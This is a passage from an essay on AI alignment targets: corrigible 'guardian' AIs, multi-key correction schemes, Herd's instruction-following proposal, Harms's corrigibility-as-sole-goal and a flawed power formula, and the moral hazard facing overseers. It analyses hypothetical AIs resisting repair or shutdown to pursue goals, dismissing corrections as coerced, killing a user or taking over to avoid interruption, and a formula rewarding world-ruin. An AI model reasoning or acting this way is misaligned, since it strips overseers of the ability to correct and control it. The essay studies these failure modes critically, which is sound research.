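Corrigibility would let the guardian's makers fix such errors when they notice them. But in Yudkowsky's version, a corrigible AI also has other goals, which it can rarely achieve once someone has switched it off or changed those goals.

The conflict between pursuing a goal and accepting correction is especially sharp for a guardian. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival will appear this year if it keeps working, and a one-in-ten chance if its makers switch it off for repairs. Judged by its goal of preventing rivals, accepting the repair is a hundred times as dangerous as refusing. An AI that makes strawberries doesn't have this problem, because its makers can switch it off for repairs without putting anyone in danger.

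A guardian must also resist attackers, since anyone who wants to build a forbidden superintelligence has a reason to disable the guardian first or send it a forged order. It must still yield to the people entitled to correct it, even though an engineer and a saboteur may cut its power in exactly the same way.

The makers could give keys to nine people and require five of them to approve any change. Suppose that each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance per year of falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others. If one key were enough, attackers could change the guardian in 61 per cent of years. If they needed five, they could do so in about one year in 1,100. But a military coup could capture all nine keyholders at once, and a corrigible guardian would then obey the generals. Its makers could tell it to ignore orders given under threat. It would then have to decide which orders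 people had given freely, and a guardian that disliked a correction might decide that someone had forced the keyholders to approve it.

Attackers may not need force if the guardian is open to argument. Goertzel's nanny was supposed to consider suggestions that it had misread its goals. In the discussion beneath Althaus's post, jimrandomh called this a "security hole", because it is very hard to make a machine open to good corrections without also making it open to bad ones. A machine that has misunderstood its goal can't check a suggestion against what its makers meant. jimrandomh thought the idea might work if the nanny listened only to a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, and if they kept their sanity and values through extremely long lives.

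Goertzel replies that people should judge the plan against the alternatives. This is fair, since a guardian that refuses all advice keeps every mistake it starts with. But comparing the plan with the alternatives doesn't help the makers decide whose advice the guardian should consider, or how much evidence it should require before accepting a correction.

Corrigibility also weakens the fixed term that was supposed to limit a guardian's mistakes, because people who can amend the guardian's goals can also extend its term. Another commenter on Althaus's post compared the nanny's two-century term to Britain's income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

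### Following instructions instead

Some alignment researchers conclude that the first superintelligence should be neither a guardian nor a sovereign. In 2024, Seth Herd argued for an AI whose only goal is to follow particular people's instructions as they mean them, checking with them before it does anything important. He compared it to a good employee who, when the boss asks for a European division, presents a plan before spending the budget. Even if the employee is sure that the boss badly needs a holiday, he asks before clearing her calendar.

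Herd argues mainly that people could correct their mistakes. An AI that follows instructions even approximately will usually obey when someone tells it to explain its plans, report its own faults or shut down, so people can use a partly successful design to improve the next one. They also don't have to settle what is good for humanity before they start. Researchers have shown that people can get good results from a slow-moving machine with an incomplete goal if they keep revising the goal.

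He admitted that such an AI could still kill its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work, or take over the world to be ready for any future command. He relied on AI improving slowly enough for people to discover such misunderstandings while the AI was still too weak to act on them.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has developed a similar proposal in which corrigibility is the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. This removes the conflict in Yudkowsky's version, because the AI has no other goal that a correction would interfere with. Harms also argued that corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values and that a near miss may be repairable. An AI that is mostly corrigible should help its makers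 fix the rest, whereas a paperclip maker resists any change to its goal.

In 2025, Harms published serious criticisms of his own proposal. The worst concerned his formula for how much power a person has. Roughly, the formula measures how much better things go by a given set of values when the person acts on those values than when the person acts on others. Let f(w, a) be the world that the AI brings about when someone holds values w but acts like a person with values a. In simplified form, the AI maximises the average of

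v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

where v and w are sets of values drawn at random, independently of each other.

A small example shows that this formula can reward an AI for ruining the world, although Harms had expected it to make the AI obedient. Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink they want is worth 1 to them, the other drink is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −10 to everyone. An AI that always serves what people ask for scores 0.5. Another AI obeys people who ask for the drink they don't want, and ruins the world whenever people ask for the one they do want. It scores 5.5, because the formula subtracts the value of the ruined world. People usually ask for what they want, so this AI would ruin the world almost at once.

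Harms's formula for a limited AI could have led it to torture people, because the formula refers to what people value. None of the researchers who had read his work seem to have noticed this. Harms concluded that people should discard the formula except as a cautionary tale, and called the episode very weak evidence that a sign error could cause mass suffering. The episode also weakens Bensinger's argument, since Harms had designed a limited AI partly because he expected near misses to be recoverable.

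He also became less confident that developers could repair a near miss in small steps, because a small improvement in an AI's behaviour might require a completely different design. Developers might also remove the signs of a fault without fixing it, as a mechanic might adjust an engine only until it stops grinding. The mechanic can drive the car to find out whether the fault is still there, but nobody can safely test a superintelligence that way.

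Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target, although Gillen persuaded him that the proposal was more brittle than it looked. He would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until people understand alignment much better. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave better on an early attempt. In October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

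An AI that only follows instructions will do a guardian's job only if somebody tells it to. Herd hoped that major governments would ban further development of such systems and use their own AIs to enforce the ban. The governments could then correct an overly broad definition of a weapon by giving a new order, which the one-rule guardian would not accept. But if a rival appeared too quickly for anyone to give an order, Herd's AI might wait. A commenter thought Harms's version would cope better because it would try to guess what its principals wanted.

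### The people who give the orders

The main drawback of keeping an AI correctable is that somebody has to control it. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses "moral hazard" to mean the temptation to direct a powerful AI towards ends that everyone else would regard as bad, such as making oneself "God-Emperor". Yudkowsky sees this as one reason to want a sovereign eventually. Arbital's *AI alignment* says that an AI that neither needs nor accepts further direction is the hardest kind of Friendly AI to build, but has the least moral hazard.

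Appointing overseers may only move the temptation to people who are even less trustworthy. Yudkowsky suggests requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree before the AI carries out a task. This requirement has to hold in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the AI in a month so that it obeyed only them, they wouldn't need the programmers' agreement.

The people who control a corrigible guardian face the same temptation to abuse their power. They can narrow the definition of a forbidden weapon so that it no longer covers vaccine factories, but they can also widen it to cover a rival party's printing presses. Even if the guardian has only a short list of rules, its makers have to weigh the mistakes they expect to make against the abuses they expect from whoever controls it.

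Herd thought developers would in any case choose an AI that follows instructions, since people prefer their own values to humanity's average and customers want an AI that works for them. He regarded struggles for control as the main danger. One of his critics doubted that obedient AI would make its users wiser, because people can ignore unwelcome truths or ask for something more pleasant. The critic was more hopeful about AIs that care about people and defend the world without asking permission.

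Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposed goals for sovereigns, adds that a limited AI doesn't prevent anyone from building a sovereign with a bad goal later. Many people who favour starting with a limited AI intend to build a sovereign afterwards. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. Cederborg argues that they also need to know whether the goal is good. He thinks some reasonable-sounding ways of combining everyone's wishes would produce a future far worse than extinction.

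He doubts that the limited AI would give people enough time to find out. Suppose it has shut down every unauthorised project and takes orders only from the UN Security Council. The five permanent members have agreed on a sovereign but want to spend some years checking its goal for hidden flaws. Then a new political movement with different values comes close to power in one of the five countries. Once in office, it could veto the launch indefinitely, so the current governments must either launch the sovereign before they finish checking it or risk losing the chance.

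Herd hoped that an obedient AI could help people choose the sovereign's goal, but he acknowledged that a flattering AI and people in a hurry might easily spoil the choice. Cederborg's more basic objection is that an AI that hasn't learned what makes a sovereign's goal bad can't notice that it is leading its users towards a bad one. That objection is probably too strong if people can build something like Carlsmith's honest oracle, which could at least warn them that they would regret the result. The oracle still could not tell them whose wishes should count when people disagree.

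If nobody can lift the guardian's ban on building a sovereign, the ban would block a good sovereign as well as a badly aimed one. If some people can lift it, the guardian protects humanity from a badly aimed sovereign only until those people decide to build a sovereign.
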